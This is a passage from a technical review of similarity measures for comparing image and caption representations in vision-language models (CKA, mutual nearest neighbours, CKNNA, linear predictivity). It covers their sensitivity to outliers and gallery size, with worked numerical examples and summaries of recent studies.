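If the variance grew like this over successive layers, the curve would rise from almost 0 to almost 1, or fall by as much, even though images and captions still agreed on the same properties. I wouldn't call the rise an error, because the growing direction does come to dominate the distances between samples. But it isn't evidence that the network has learned to relate more of an image's content to its caption.

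CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions, which also matters within a single network. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Ding and colleagues that removing low-variance principal components barely affects CKA, even when the removal makes a classifier trained on the representation much less accurate.

### When a coordinate or a few samples decide the score

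Centring the columns removes any coordinate that has the same value in every sample, however large. CKA is therefore less distorted than cosine similarity by outlier dimensions that are nearly constant, but more distorted by those that vary, because the score squares their variance.

Averaging over tokens makes a spike vary with caption length, even if the spike is identical in every caption. If each caption has one spike of 500 and lengths are spread evenly from 10 to 20 tokens, the spike's coordinate has a variance of about 61 after averaging. With the token contents from the worked example on massive activations, each of the other 4,095 coordinates has a variance of about 0.3. If these coordinates are uncorrelated, the spike supplies about 91% of $\sum_j\mu_j^2$, and the caption table mostly reflects caption length. If caption length is unrelated to the image vectors, CKA would fall to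 about 30% of its value without the spike. Leaving sink tokens out of the average avoids this.

Single samples can dominate in the same way. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied large image classifiers in which long runs of consecutive layers had very high CKA with one another. Within these blocks, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance. CKA is then close to $r_{11}^2$, the squared correlation between the first components of two layers.

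A small group of images produced that component. Their values along it were orders of magnitude above the median. These "dominant datapoints" had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in an identical network trained from different starting weights. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant images, the blocks disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. The blocks were strongest with the linear kernel, but the other kernels they tried were sensitive to the same images.

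These were convolutional networks trained on small images, and the comparison was between layers of one network. In an image-text comparison, the effect would depend on the captions. People seldom mention a plain background, so the captions of the dominant images would probably not stand out from the rest, and CKA would be low even if the other images agreed well with their captions.

Davari and colleagues work out the effect of outliers exactly. They take two identical copies of a representation, move some of the samples in one copy by the same distance in the same direction, and derive the value that linear CKA approaches as the distance grows. When a single sample $\hat x$ out of $n$ ends up far from the others, that value is

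$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|\hat x\|^2}{\text{mean}\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\hat x$ is the sample's original, centred position. $D$ is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the samples effectively occupy. It equals 100 for 100 directions of equal variance, but only 3.9 in the example with variances of 100 and 1. For 1,000 samples, a $D$ of 25 and an outlier that began at a typical distance from the mean, the limit is 0.005. Two representations that are identical for 999 of 1,000 samples can therefore score almost 0.

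An outlier at a finite distance can also distort CKA. With the same numbers, moving it 14 times the typical distance from the mean, in a direction where the other samples don't vary, lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.7, and moving it 30 times the typical distance lowers CKA to about 0.2. If instead one pair is an outlier in both modalities, 14 times as far out as the rest, CKA is about 0.5 even when the other 999 images have nothing in common with their captions.

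Davari and colleagues also show that moving samples can lower CKA without affecting how well a classifier separates them. Suppose a flat boundary separates indoor from outdoor photographs. Sliding all the outdoor ones parallel to the boundary keeps every photograph on the correct side with the same margin, but CKA between the old and new positions can drop sharply. They also adjust networks to make CKA high or low with little change in the networks' behavior.

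Part of this sensitivity comes from using the size of each distance instead of its rank. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that CKA can differ between representations that rank all the distances between samples identically, and gives a case in which the neighbour structure agrees exactly but CKA is close to zero. This happens when the samples vary along few effective directions. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes scores that use only the order of distances. It tests scores on representations in which 98% of the points are identical, and argues that a reliable score should stay close to 1. The possible error in its own scores depends only on the share of outliers, not on how far away they are.

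Two checks that take little compute can help show whether a few outliers or a single direction dominates a CKA curve. The first is to recompute the curve without the 1% of pairs furthest from the mean in either modality, leaving out the same pairs at every layer. The second is to plot $\lambda_1^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ for the images and the equivalent for the captions. If either is close to 1, a single direction determines most of the score. Scaling every vector to length 1 after centring also limits the influence of any one sample, though a group of outliers pointing the same way can still form a strong direction.

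### CKA between images and captions

The best-known image-text results come from Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* They compared many image encoders with text encoders, most of which were trained to give sentences of similar meaning similar vectors. On 5,000 COCO pairs, the image model DINOv2 and the text model All-Roberta-large-v1 had a CKA of 0.72, comparable to the scores of CLIP models, although neither had learned from images paired with text. They left out GPT-style language models because getting one vector for a whole sentence from them is not straightforward, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a VLM's hidden states.

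They then shuffled some of the captions.

| Share of pairs shuffled | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The score falls faster than the share of correct pairs because each table entry involves two samples and is right only if both are paired correctly. Shuffling 20% of the pairs leaves about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the entries intact, and 64% of 0.72 is 0.46. The table also shows that the original 0.72 was not mostly due to chance.

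Maniparambil and colleagues also drew heatmaps of CKA across layers, which showed low values for early image layers and higher values for later ones. The choice of image layer mattered far more than the choice of text layer. The heatmap for CLIP's two encoders showed a similar pattern, but CLIP differed in a matching test. Given 320 known pairs, an algorithm had to assign 500 shuffled captions to their images by maximising CKA. With the last text layer of All-Roberta-large-v1, accuracy at five successively deeper layers of DINOv2 was 1%, 2%, 20%, 45% and 67%. For CLIP, it rose from 29% at the last hidden layers to 79% after the final projections.

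Their multilingual comparison shows the same discrepancy between CKA and matching. They compared CLIP's image encoder with CLIP's own text encoder and with a multilingual sentence encoder trained without images. For English captions, the sentence encoder had the higher CKA, 0.65 against 0.57, but CLIP matched 82% of the captions correctly and the sentence encoder only 52%. The matching methods differed, since CLIP can use cosine similarity directly, but a higher CKA does not necessarily mean that images are easier to pair with their captions. Very low values were more informative. For Russian, which CLIP's text encoder can't process meaningfully, CKA was 0.08 and accuracy was below 1%.

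Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, a step called stretching, raised matching accuracy from 49% to 57% without any other refinement. The variance weighting had evidently obscured some useful agreement in the coordinates with lower variance.

*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) tests the coarseness of CKA more directly. It replaced every caption in COCO and Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, with a similar caption from a different image. Human annotators judged most of the replacements wrong, but most of CKA's margin remained. In the problems it tested, swapping near neighbours also gave a higher CKA score than the true pairing, so an algorithm that maximised CKA exactly would not recover the original pairs.

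A CKA curve mainly shows at which layers images and captions fall into the same broad groups. It is much weaker evidence on whether an image is closer to its own caption than to a similar one. CKA does respond to the details of a caption, though. When *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* repeated its main analyses with linear CKA, the score fell if captions kept only their nouns, or only their nouns and verbs, or had their words scrambled. The score also fell significantly when the images kept only background material such as grass or sky. The drop was smaller and not significant when they kept only the objects.

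### How similar the two tables could be

Even two perfect models might not reach a CKA of 1, because a caption leaves out much of what is in a photograph. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that this sets a lasting limit. In one of its examples from COCO, the captions of two photographs of small birds on branches have a cosine similarity of 0.97, while the photographs have a similarity of −0.06.

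One study took the cosine between two images and the cosine between their captions, then computed the root mean square of the difference over the dataset. Like CKA, this compares images with images and captions with captions. The difference was roughly three times as large across modalities as between two sentence encoders. It was 3.3 times as large with DINOv3 for the images and a small sentence encoder for the captions, and 2.9 times as large with CLIP's image and text encoders. Between two sizes of DINOv3, it was 1.3 times as large.

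The factor of three depends heavily on which models are compared within a modality, and these were two sizes from the same family. The difference between DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder was 10.9 times the baseline, far more than between images and text. A likely reason is that CLIP's vectors lie in a narrow cone, so all its cosines are higher. The measure doesn't centre the vectors, so it counts this offset as disagreement, whereas CKA would remove it. I therefore trust the examples more than the ratio as evidence that images and captions contain different information.

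Gideoni and colleagues connect their argument to CKA through a simple identity. If $\hat K$ and $\hat L$ are the centred tables, each divided by its length, then

$$\|\hat K-\hat L\|_F^2=2\,(1-\text{CKA}),$$

so any lower limit on the difference between the tables is an upper limit on CKA. A CKA of 0.72 corresponds to a squared difference of 0.56, where two tables with nothing in common would have 2. The identity doesn't say how much of that difference comes from missing information and how much from the models, which might still improve.

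They also tested whether the mismatch matters when a VLM learns to connect the two modalities. They trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with an image encoder that had been trained without text, and left several familiar concepts out of the paired training data. The model named these concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% when the training data included them. The image encoder and the language model each already represented the concepts, so most of the failure came from the connection between them. But 21.5% is well above zero, which suggests that the two spaces share enough structure for some concepts to carry over without paired examples.

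## Mutual nearest neighbours

CKA uses the similarity of every sample to every other sample, so a few distant samples can dominate it. Mutual nearest neighbours (mutual kNN) uses only the identity of each sample's closest neighbours. For each image-caption pair, it lists the $k$ images most similar to the image and the $k$ captions most similar to the caption, then counts how many pairs are on both lists. If $\mathcal N_k^x(i)$ is the image list for pair $i$ and $\mathcal N_k^y(i)$ is the caption list, the score over $n$ pairs is

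$$m_{k\text{NN}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\mathcal N_k^x(i)\cap\mathcal N_k^y(i)|}{k}.$$

The score is 1 if the two lists always match and 0 if they never overlap. For unrelated representations, the expected score is $k/(n-1)$, the probability that a given image neighbour is also on the caption list.

### Six pairs worked by hand

Suppose every vector has two dimensions and length 1, so its angle describes it completely. The nearest neighbours by cosine similarity are then the vectors with the closest angles. The table uses $k=2$.

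| Pair | Image angle | Caption angle | Two nearest images | Two nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: surfer on a beach | 0° | 143° | D, G | D, B | 1 |
| D: dog on a beach | 10° | 131° | S, G | G, S | 2 |
| G: dog on grass | 25° | 125° | D, S | D, C | 1 |
| B: bus in a street | 55° | 160° | L, C | S, D | 0 |
| L: living room with a sofa | 70° | 100° | C, B | C, G | 1 |
| C: cat on a sofa | 78° | 115° | L, B | G, L | 1 |

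The lists share 6 of 12 entries, so the score is 0.5. They differ partly because the images group by scene, whereas the captions put the cat next to the dogs. With only six pairs, the chance level is 2/5, or 0.4, so 0.5 is hardly evidence of agreement. With 1,024 pairs and $k=10$, the chance level is about 0.01.

Pair D has a perfect score even though its image and caption are 121° apart (a cosine of −0.52). Rotating all six captions by the same angle would change that cosine but none of the neighbour lists. The calculation never compares an image with a caption, so a modality gap cannot lower the score.

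The score doesn't depend on the order of a list or on the distances either. Two representations can have a score of 1 even if neighbours are close together in one and far apart in the other. *From Plato to Aristotle* cites a proof that if the score is 1 at every $k$ and there are no ties, sample $j$ is closer to $i$ than sample $l$ is in one space exactly when it is in the other. A high score at one value of $k$ is much weaker evidence that the spaces match in this way.

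*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared mutual kNN with the RBF version of CKA on the same vision and language models. After a correction for chance, mutual kNN similarity was significant at every $k$ tested, but CKA similarity with a very narrow bandwidth was not. The paper concludes that image and text representations match in which samples are close, but not in how close they are.

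### CKNNA and cycle-kNN

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define a score between CKA and mutual kNN, called centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA). It multiplies the centred similarities as CKA does, but only for neighbours that both spaces share:

$$A(K,L)=\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij},\qquad \text{CKNNA}=\frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}} .$$

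Here $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the similarity tables for images and captions after subtracting each row's mean. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is on both of $i$'s lists and 0 otherwise. In the example, 6 of the 30 ordered combinations of two pairs enter $A(K,L)$. Replacing every product of similarities with 1 would give the mutual kNN score, 6/12. If $k$ is large enough to cover the whole dataset, CKNNA becomes CKA.

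Cycle-kNN tests whether moving to a nearest neighbour in one space, and then again in the other, returns to the starting pair. With $k=1$, the test starts from an image, moves to its nearest image, switches to that image's caption and finds the nearest caption. The cat succeeds because it leads to the living room and back to the cat. The bus fails because it also leads to the living room and then to the cat. Three of the six pairs return to where they started (D, G and C). Three also return when starting from the captions, but they are S, D and L. In general, the two directions can give different scores, whereas mutual kNN and CKNNA are symmetric.

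Huh and colleagues describe "mutual kNN" in two ways. Their formula divides the number of shared neighbours by $k$, but their table of metrics lists the score as intersection over union, which divides by the number of distinct samples across the two lists. If $k = 2$ and the lists share one sample, the formula gives 1/2 and intersection over union gives 1/3. For the whole example, the scores are 0.50 and 0.39.

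### How extreme values change the neighbours

Most studies find neighbours by cosine similarity within each space, so the problems with cosines can still affect the neighbour lists. A constant offset is usually the less serious problem. It changes the cosines between images but not their order, as long as the content parts of the vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to the offset.

A shared offset can change the order of cosine neighbours when the content parts differ in length. Take an image with content (1, 0) and two candidates with content (3, 0) and (0.7, 0.7). The first candidate is nearer by cosine, with 1 against 0.71. If all three vectors have an extra coordinate equal to 10, the cosines become 0.982 and 0.997, so the second candidate is nearer. The second is also nearer by Euclidean distance, with or without the extra coordinate. A large offset therefore makes cosine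 neighbours resemble Euclidean ones, and a growing mean vector could move a mutual kNN curve even if the content stays the same. Centring each modality before the search prevents this.

A coordinate that varies a lot distorts the choice of neighbours more. Suppose that 4,095 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two random samples is then about 8,190, with a standard deviation of 181. If one more coordinate has a standard deviation of 30, two samples that differ by 30 in that coordinate have an additional squared distance of 900, about five times that standard deviation. Such samples will almost never be neighbours, even if the rest of their vectors are similar. Real hidden states are less vulnerable because they vary in far fewer effective directions. With 50 effective directions and the same total variance, the standard deviation of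 the squared distance rises from 181 to about 1,640, which is larger than the additional 900.

A single extreme sample affects the score much less than it affects CKA. If one image moves far away from all the others, its own neighbour list changes and it drops off the lists that included it, an average of ten when $k=10$. With 1,024 pairs, this typically changes the score by no more than about 0.002, while CKA can fall almost to 0. The exception is a pair that lies close to everything in both spaces, perhaps a blank image with an empty caption. It would be on every list and could raise the score by as much as 0.1.

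Before searching for neighbours, Huh and colleagues scale the vectors to length 1 and truncate all elements above the 95th percentile, because transformers have outlier coordinates. In normally distributed data, 95% of values lie within about two standard deviations of the mean, so truncating by magnitude would reduce a spike of 500 standard deviations to about 2. The limit adapts to the data, so it also truncates spikes that averaging over tokens has shrunk.

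The order of truncation and scaling matters. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) follows the same protocol but describes scaling first. Scaling divides a vector of 4,096 ordinary values and one spike of 500 by about 504, compared with 64 for a vector without the spike. Truncation then removes most of the spike and leaves the vector about an eighth as long as the others. If the search uses dot products without scaling again, this sample will seem dissimilar to everything, a problem that truncating first avoids.

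Truncating by magnitude is also safer, because a limit at the 95th percentile of the signed values would leave large negative values untouched. A drawback of truncation is that it alters one value in twenty, and most of those are not outliers. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* mentions only scaling to length 1 in its setup, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with those of the other two studies.

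### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made mutual kNN popular for comparing vision and language models. They argue that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge towards a common statistical model of the world, whichever kind of data they learn from. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis because they compare images and text to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

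To compare representations across modalities, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image-caption pairs from WIT and $k=10$. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes, trained in different ways, and included DINOv2 and CLIP. They represented each image by its CLS token and each caption by the average over its tokens, then scored every combination of an image layer and a text layer and reported the maximum. Using the last text token instead of the average gave no strong signal. Adding a prompt that asked what the image shows improved the last token's results, but they were still slightly worse than the average's.

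Language models that predicted text better also had higher scores with vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. CLIP had higher scores than the models trained only on images, but its scores fell after further training to classify ImageNet photographs. In a separate test, longer, more detailed captions gave higher scores than shorter captions of the same images.

The highest score was 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score falls short of 1 mostly because of noise or because of major differences between the representations.

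*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses mutual kNN because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. The paper sensibly points out that CKA also counts how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. In CKNNA, small values of $k$ gave a clear trend with model quality and large values did not. Since mutual kNN was chosen after CKA had shown little, there is good reason to test the trend on new data.

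### From a thousand candidates to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues ran that test by keeping the 1,024 WIT pairs as queries but searching for neighbours in much larger galleries (sets of candidates) of up to one million WIT pairs and 15 million LAION pairs. With DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, the score at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 in the original gallery to 0.008 in the largest, and the score at $k=1$ fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

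A larger gallery makes the test harder because it contains better candidates. In the small gallery, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour was 0.80 for images in DINOv2 and 0.50 for captions in OpenLLaMA. With a million candidates, these rose to 0.91 and 0.76. Among 1,024 pairs, a photograph of a car may have only one other car to match, so that pair is the nearest neighbour in both models. Among a million, the nearest image may show a car in the same pose while the nearest caption describes a car of the same make, so the two models have different nearest neighbours even though both are reasonable matches.

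Agreement on broad categories alone could produce this pattern. For example, two models could sort samples perfectly into the same 100 equal categories but order the samples within each category in unrelated ways.

| Gallery | $k$ | $k$ as a share of the gallery | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 1.00 |

The real scores behaved similarly, remaining stable when Koepke and colleagues let $k$ grow with the gallery, at 1% of the candidates. They therefore also reject the contrast in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* between local agreement, which remains after correction for chance, and global agreement, which largely doesn't. With about 1,000 samples, ten neighbours are already 1% of the gallery, so in their view both scores reflect the same broad categories. Their objection to the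 word "local" seems right, but it doesn't explain why the two scores respond differently to the correction.

The score doesn't always collapse in a large gallery. Between two sizes of OpenLLaMA, it stayed at 0.59–0.62 at $k=1$ for every gallery size up to a million, and between two sizes of DINOv2 it stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the image-text test with other models, with layers chosen again for each gallery, and with detailed captions of about 500 words written by a Gemini model. The detailed captions raised the scores, but in every case the scores still declined as the gallery grew. Many of the matches that remained in the largest galleries were near-duplicates that the filtering had missed, such as the same photograph cropped slightly differently.

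The score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, which is less than one in a million with 15 million candidates. (Koepke and colleagues give a factor of about 800, which would fit a gallery of one million.) They reply that 1% agreement does not amount to convergence, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. The two points are compatible. A layer-wise curve from 1,000 pairs is informative, but it is not evidence about fine distinctions.

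Koepke and colleagues also found that, in the gallery of a million, better language models no longer had clearly higher scores at $k=10$, although the trend returned when $k$ was 1% of the gallery. They then tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 pairs. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores less well than the newer models' own average did. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on a measure of text prediction, the trend partly continued.

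The mutual kNN score depends on how many captions each image has. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 11 generated captions per image and another with 12 generated images per prompt. The score fell as they added captions or images, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. In the modality with several versions of each item, those versions take up most of the nearest-neighbour list, while the other modality has only one version of each item. Using one caption per image avoids this problem when measuring the score across layers. Two layer-wise curves are comparable only if they use the same $n$ and $k$.

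In a further test on ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues tried to locate the disagreement using representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' distances between all pairs of samples. They used the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling. Image-text agreement reached 83–92% of this ceiling by CKA but only 51–58% by RSA. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in the CKA score.

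They conclude that the gap is largest in the finest structure, but one of their own results fits this poorly. Within single ImageNet classes, where only fine differences remain, RSA reached 77–85% of the ceiling, which is higher than across all the images together. The decline in larger galleries is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

### Layers, dimensions and captions

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* again uses 1,024 pairs and $k=10$. Its heatmap for DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B shows image-text agreement mainly in the later layers of both models. The peak of 0.143 is low compared with the scores between models of the same modality. Two vision models reach 0.538 in their later layers, and their heatmap has three broad blocks with scores above 0.3, so layers resemble those at a similar depth in the other model. Qwen3-8B and a language model adapted to produce text embeddings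 reach about 0.5 across many early and middle layers.

A low image-text score in the early layers of DINOv3 probably means that those layers group images by properties that captions rarely mention, such as texture or colour. It can't mean that the layers lack stable neighbours, because the vision heatmap shows that images have similar neighbours in another vision model.

To find how many dimensions the agreement needs, the study also applies PCA to each layer and computes the score from the leading components only. On WIT, keeping enough components to retain 40% of the variance preserves or slightly raises the score for most models, and about 100 dimensions capture most of the score. The language models' widths are in the thousands, but 1,024 samples can vary in at most 1,023 dimensions, so 100 is about a tenth of what was available if the PCA used the same samples. PCA also normally subtracts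 the mean, which could account for some of the slight improvement. With very few components the score collapses, so the agreement does not come from one or two dominant directions.

Captions explain part of the disagreement about language performance. The study compared 21 language models' scores with their results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using the best layers for each model.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value |
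|---|---|---|
| CC3M (short, synthetic) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| WIT (short, noisy) | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI (long, written by people) | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortened to 10% | 0.59 | 0.005 |

Length alone can't explain the difference, because the trend remains when a model shortens the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length. The study attributes the difference to clean captions that describe what is visible. DOCCI scores also correlated with results on the ARC science questions (0.73), but not significantly with GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

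These results only partly conflict with those of Koepke and colleagues. They all use ten neighbours among 1,024 candidates, a setting in which Koepke and colleagues also find broad agreement. The study also tested smaller galleries, down to 102 pairs, but not larger ones of up to a million. The two studies differ on whether the trend continues for newer models. The captions are probably the main reason, since Koepke and colleagues tested those models on WIT.

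For comparison, the study measured models with randomly initialised weights, models trained to match images with text, and pairs of models from the same modality. The next table gives the scores for the models trained to match images with text, using their final embeddings.

| Model | WIT | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

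The best combinations of separately trained vision and language models score above 0.3 on COCO and DOCCI, higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2 but lower than Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. Two models of the same modality reach about 0.5. The DOCCI comparison is slightly unfair to CLIP and SigLIP 2, because their text encoders accept only 77 and 64 tokens, so the study split longer captions into pieces and averaged their vectors. COCO captions are short, so this limit doesn't affect the comparison there.

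Models with no common training can, surprisingly, score higher than CLIP on mutual kNN. CLIP's training rewards placing an image closer to its own caption than to the others, but it doesn't require the other images around the image to have the same order as the other captions around its caption. A higher mutual kNN score therefore doesn't mean that two models would be better at finding the right caption for an image.

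### Two scores inside one model

*The Narrow Gate* shows how far cosine similarity and neighbour overlap can diverge within a single VLM. The paper measured the median cosine between image and text tokens at each layer, using 10,000 image-caption pairs from Flickr30k. The median stayed below 0.10 throughout Chameleon and fell from about 0.2 to 0 in Emu3, both of which are native multimodal models. In LLaVA-OneVision, which builds on a pretrained language model, it rose from a level similar to Emu3's starting value to 0.5.

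The paper tests whether image tokens carry meaning by comparing their nearest neighbours with a reference list from outside the VLM. It uses the mutual kNN formula with $k=30$. For COCO, the reference neighbours come from the captions, which a separate text encoder turns into vectors. For ImageNet, they come from the class labels, and all images of the same class count as neighbours, so an overlap of 0.4 means that 12 of an image's 30 nearest neighbours show the same kind of animal.

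| Model | Image-text cosine across the layers | Overlap with ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Below 0.10 throughout | Rises above 0.4 for the end-of-image token and stays high |
| Emu3 | From about 0.2 down to 0 | Rises above 0.25 for the end-of-image token and stays high |
| LLaVA-OneVision | From about 0.2 up to 0.5 | Stays above 0.4 for the tokens inside the image |

In Chameleon, the overlap rises sharply after the first few layers while the cosine hardly changes. In LLaVA-OneVision, the cosine more than doubles while the overlap remains stable. The overlap does not support two conclusions that someone might draw from the cosine curves alone, that Chameleon never relates images to meaning and that LLaVA-OneVision does so gradually.

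However, the cosine column compares the VLM's image tokens with its own text tokens, while the overlap column compares its image tokens with labels that people assigned. Chameleon might still sort images by animal in one way and sentences about animals in another. Testing this would require the mutual kNN score between the VLM's hidden states for images and for captions, each from its own forward pass.

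The shape of that curve would probably depend on which token is used. In Chameleon, the tokens inside the image match the classes in the early layers but gradually lose this information after layer 10, while the end-of-image token still has it. Agreement could therefore fade in the second half of the network if it is measured on an average of the image tokens, but last to the end if it is measured on the end-of-image token.

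## Linear predictivity

If an image's vector contains the same information as its caption's vector, one should be predictable from the other. Linear predictivity tests this with a linear map, which predicts each coordinate of one vector as a weighted sum of the other's coordinates.

### Fitting and testing a map

Let $X$ hold one image vector per row and $Y$ the matching caption vectors. To predict captions from images, a researcher takes five steps.

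1. Split the pairs into a training set and a test set, with all the captions of an image on the same side.
2. Standardise each coordinate with the training set's means and standard deviations, and apply the same numbers to the test set.
3. Fit the weights $W$ on the training pairs by ridge regression, which minimises $\|XW-Y\|_F^2+\lambda\|W\|_F^2$.
4. Choose the penalty $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the training set, which means fitting on part of it and checking on the rest.
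5. Predict the test captions and compare the predictions with the real vectors.

The penalty shrinks the weights much more along some directions than others. Ridge regression keeps a share $nv/(nv+\lambda)$ of the weight that ordinary regression would assign to a principal direction of the predictor with variance $v$, where $n$ is the number of training pairs. With $n=\lambda=800$, it keeps 99% of the weight for a variance of 100, half for a variance of 1 and only 1% for a variance of 0.01. Ridge regression therefore relies mostly on the directions in which the predictor varies most.

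There are two common ways to score the predictions. One is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual values, computed for each target coordinate and then averaged. The other is the explained variance,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\|Y-\hat Y\|_F^2}{\|Y-\bar Y\|_F^2},$$

where $\hat Y$ holds the predictions and $\bar Y$ the mean vector. If every prediction is half as far from the mean as the real value, the correlation is 1 but $R^2$ is 0.75. $R^2$ is negative when the predictions are worse than the mean.

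*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* uses $R^2$ to judge how well a vision encoder suits a particular language model. It fits a linear map from the encoder's image vectors to the language model's averaged caption states at the second-to-last layer. It uses a random half of the image-caption pairs to choose the penalty and fit the map, then tests the map on the other half.

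### Why the two directions differ

Suppose an image vector has a single coordinate $c$ for content, while the caption vector has the same $c$ and a second coordinate $w$ for wording that is unrelated to the image. A linear map from captions to images can give $w$ zero weight and predict the image vector perfectly. A map from images to captions predicts $c$ perfectly but cannot predict $w$, so its average correlation across the two coordinates is 0.5. With enough training pairs, coordinates like $w$ do little harm in the predictor, but they always lower the score when they are in the target.

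A higher score from language to vision than from vision to language therefore suggests that caption vectors vary more in ways unrelated to image vectors than image vectors do in ways unrelated to caption vectors. It does not mean that a caption contains more information about the scene than the photograph does.

The average correlation also depends on the target's coordinate system. Rotating the two caption coordinates by 45° gives $(c+w)/\sqrt2$ and $(c-w)/\sqrt2$. If $c$ and $w$ have equal variance, the image predicts each of these with a correlation of 0.71, so the average rises from 0.5 to 0.71 although the information is the same. $R^2$ is 0.5 before and after the rotation. Small differences in average correlation between the two directions are therefore hard to interpret.

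Noise also has different effects on the source and the target. *When to Align, When to Predict* (2026) trained image and caption encoders on COCO to predict one modality from the other, at increasing levels of style distortion in the images. Image-to-text training gave worse results as the distortion increased, but text-to-image training was hardly affected. In the paper's linear theory, what the encoders learn does not depend on the target's covariance. Independent noise in the target likewise leaves a regression map unchanged on average, though it still lowers the held-out score. The experiment measured classification-style accuracy with a single run per condition, so it supports the theory only loosely.

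### Predictivity across the layers

He, Trott and Khosla applied linear predictivity to separately trained models in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*. Their main vision models were DINOv2 transformers, and their language models came from the BLOOM and OpenLLaMA families. They sampled 1,000 COCO images with captions, and represented each image by its CLS token and each caption by the average of its tokens. They chose $\lambda$ from 17 values between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{8}$, and the score was the Pearson correlation averaged over target coordinates and five test folds.

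Scores were low between the earliest layers and highest in the middle to late layers of both kinds of model. Even early language layers predicted late vision layers well. Early vision layers predicted no language layer well, and vision-to-language scores rose gradually with depth. Language-to-vision scores were higher overall. The same patterns appeared on Flickr8k, another set of captioned photographs, and with language models from the Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM families.

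He, Trott and Khosla conclude that text moves away from its surface form faster than images do, but part of this result may have a simpler explanation. A caption includes the names of objects in the image, and the average of its early word vectors already reflects which words it contains. A linear map could connect those words to the object categories represented in late DINOv2 layers without any deeper processing of the text.

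Their controls changed either the images or the captions. The table gives the results for the main models.

| Change | Language to vision | Vision to language |
|---|---|---|
| Images in greyscale | No significant change | No significant change |
| Images rotated by 15° | No significant change | Slightly higher |
| Images with objects only | Lower | Lower |
| Images with background only | Lower still | Lower still |
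| Captions with nouns only | No drop | Lower |
| Captions with nouns and verbs only | No drop | Lower |
| Captions with scrambled words | No drop | Largest drop |

The image results are good evidence that the score depends on what a photograph shows. The score fell even when the altered images were used to predict the unchanged captions, so the altered image vectors must have had less usable information about the captions.

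The evidence on word order is weaker. Scrambling the captions lowered the score when they were the target, but not when they were the predictor. Random word order may add variation that no image could predict, which would lower the score even if the image vectors contained nothing about word order. But in the additional language models, every change to the captions lowered the score in both directions, so word order may matter more for those models. Greyscale images also lowered those models' scores slightly, perhaps because captions mention colours.

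The significance tests compare eight combinations of models on the same images. They show that an effect is consistent across these models, but provide little evidence of how much it would vary with a different sample of images.

He, Trott and Khosla also used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people choose between two images generated from the same prompt. The preferred images had higher scores than the rejected ones in both directions. They interpreted this as evidence that the models share fine distinctions with human judges. But they computed each score over a whole group of images, and the preferred images may just be clearer, which would make their vectors easier to relate to any text.

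### Averaging several captions or images

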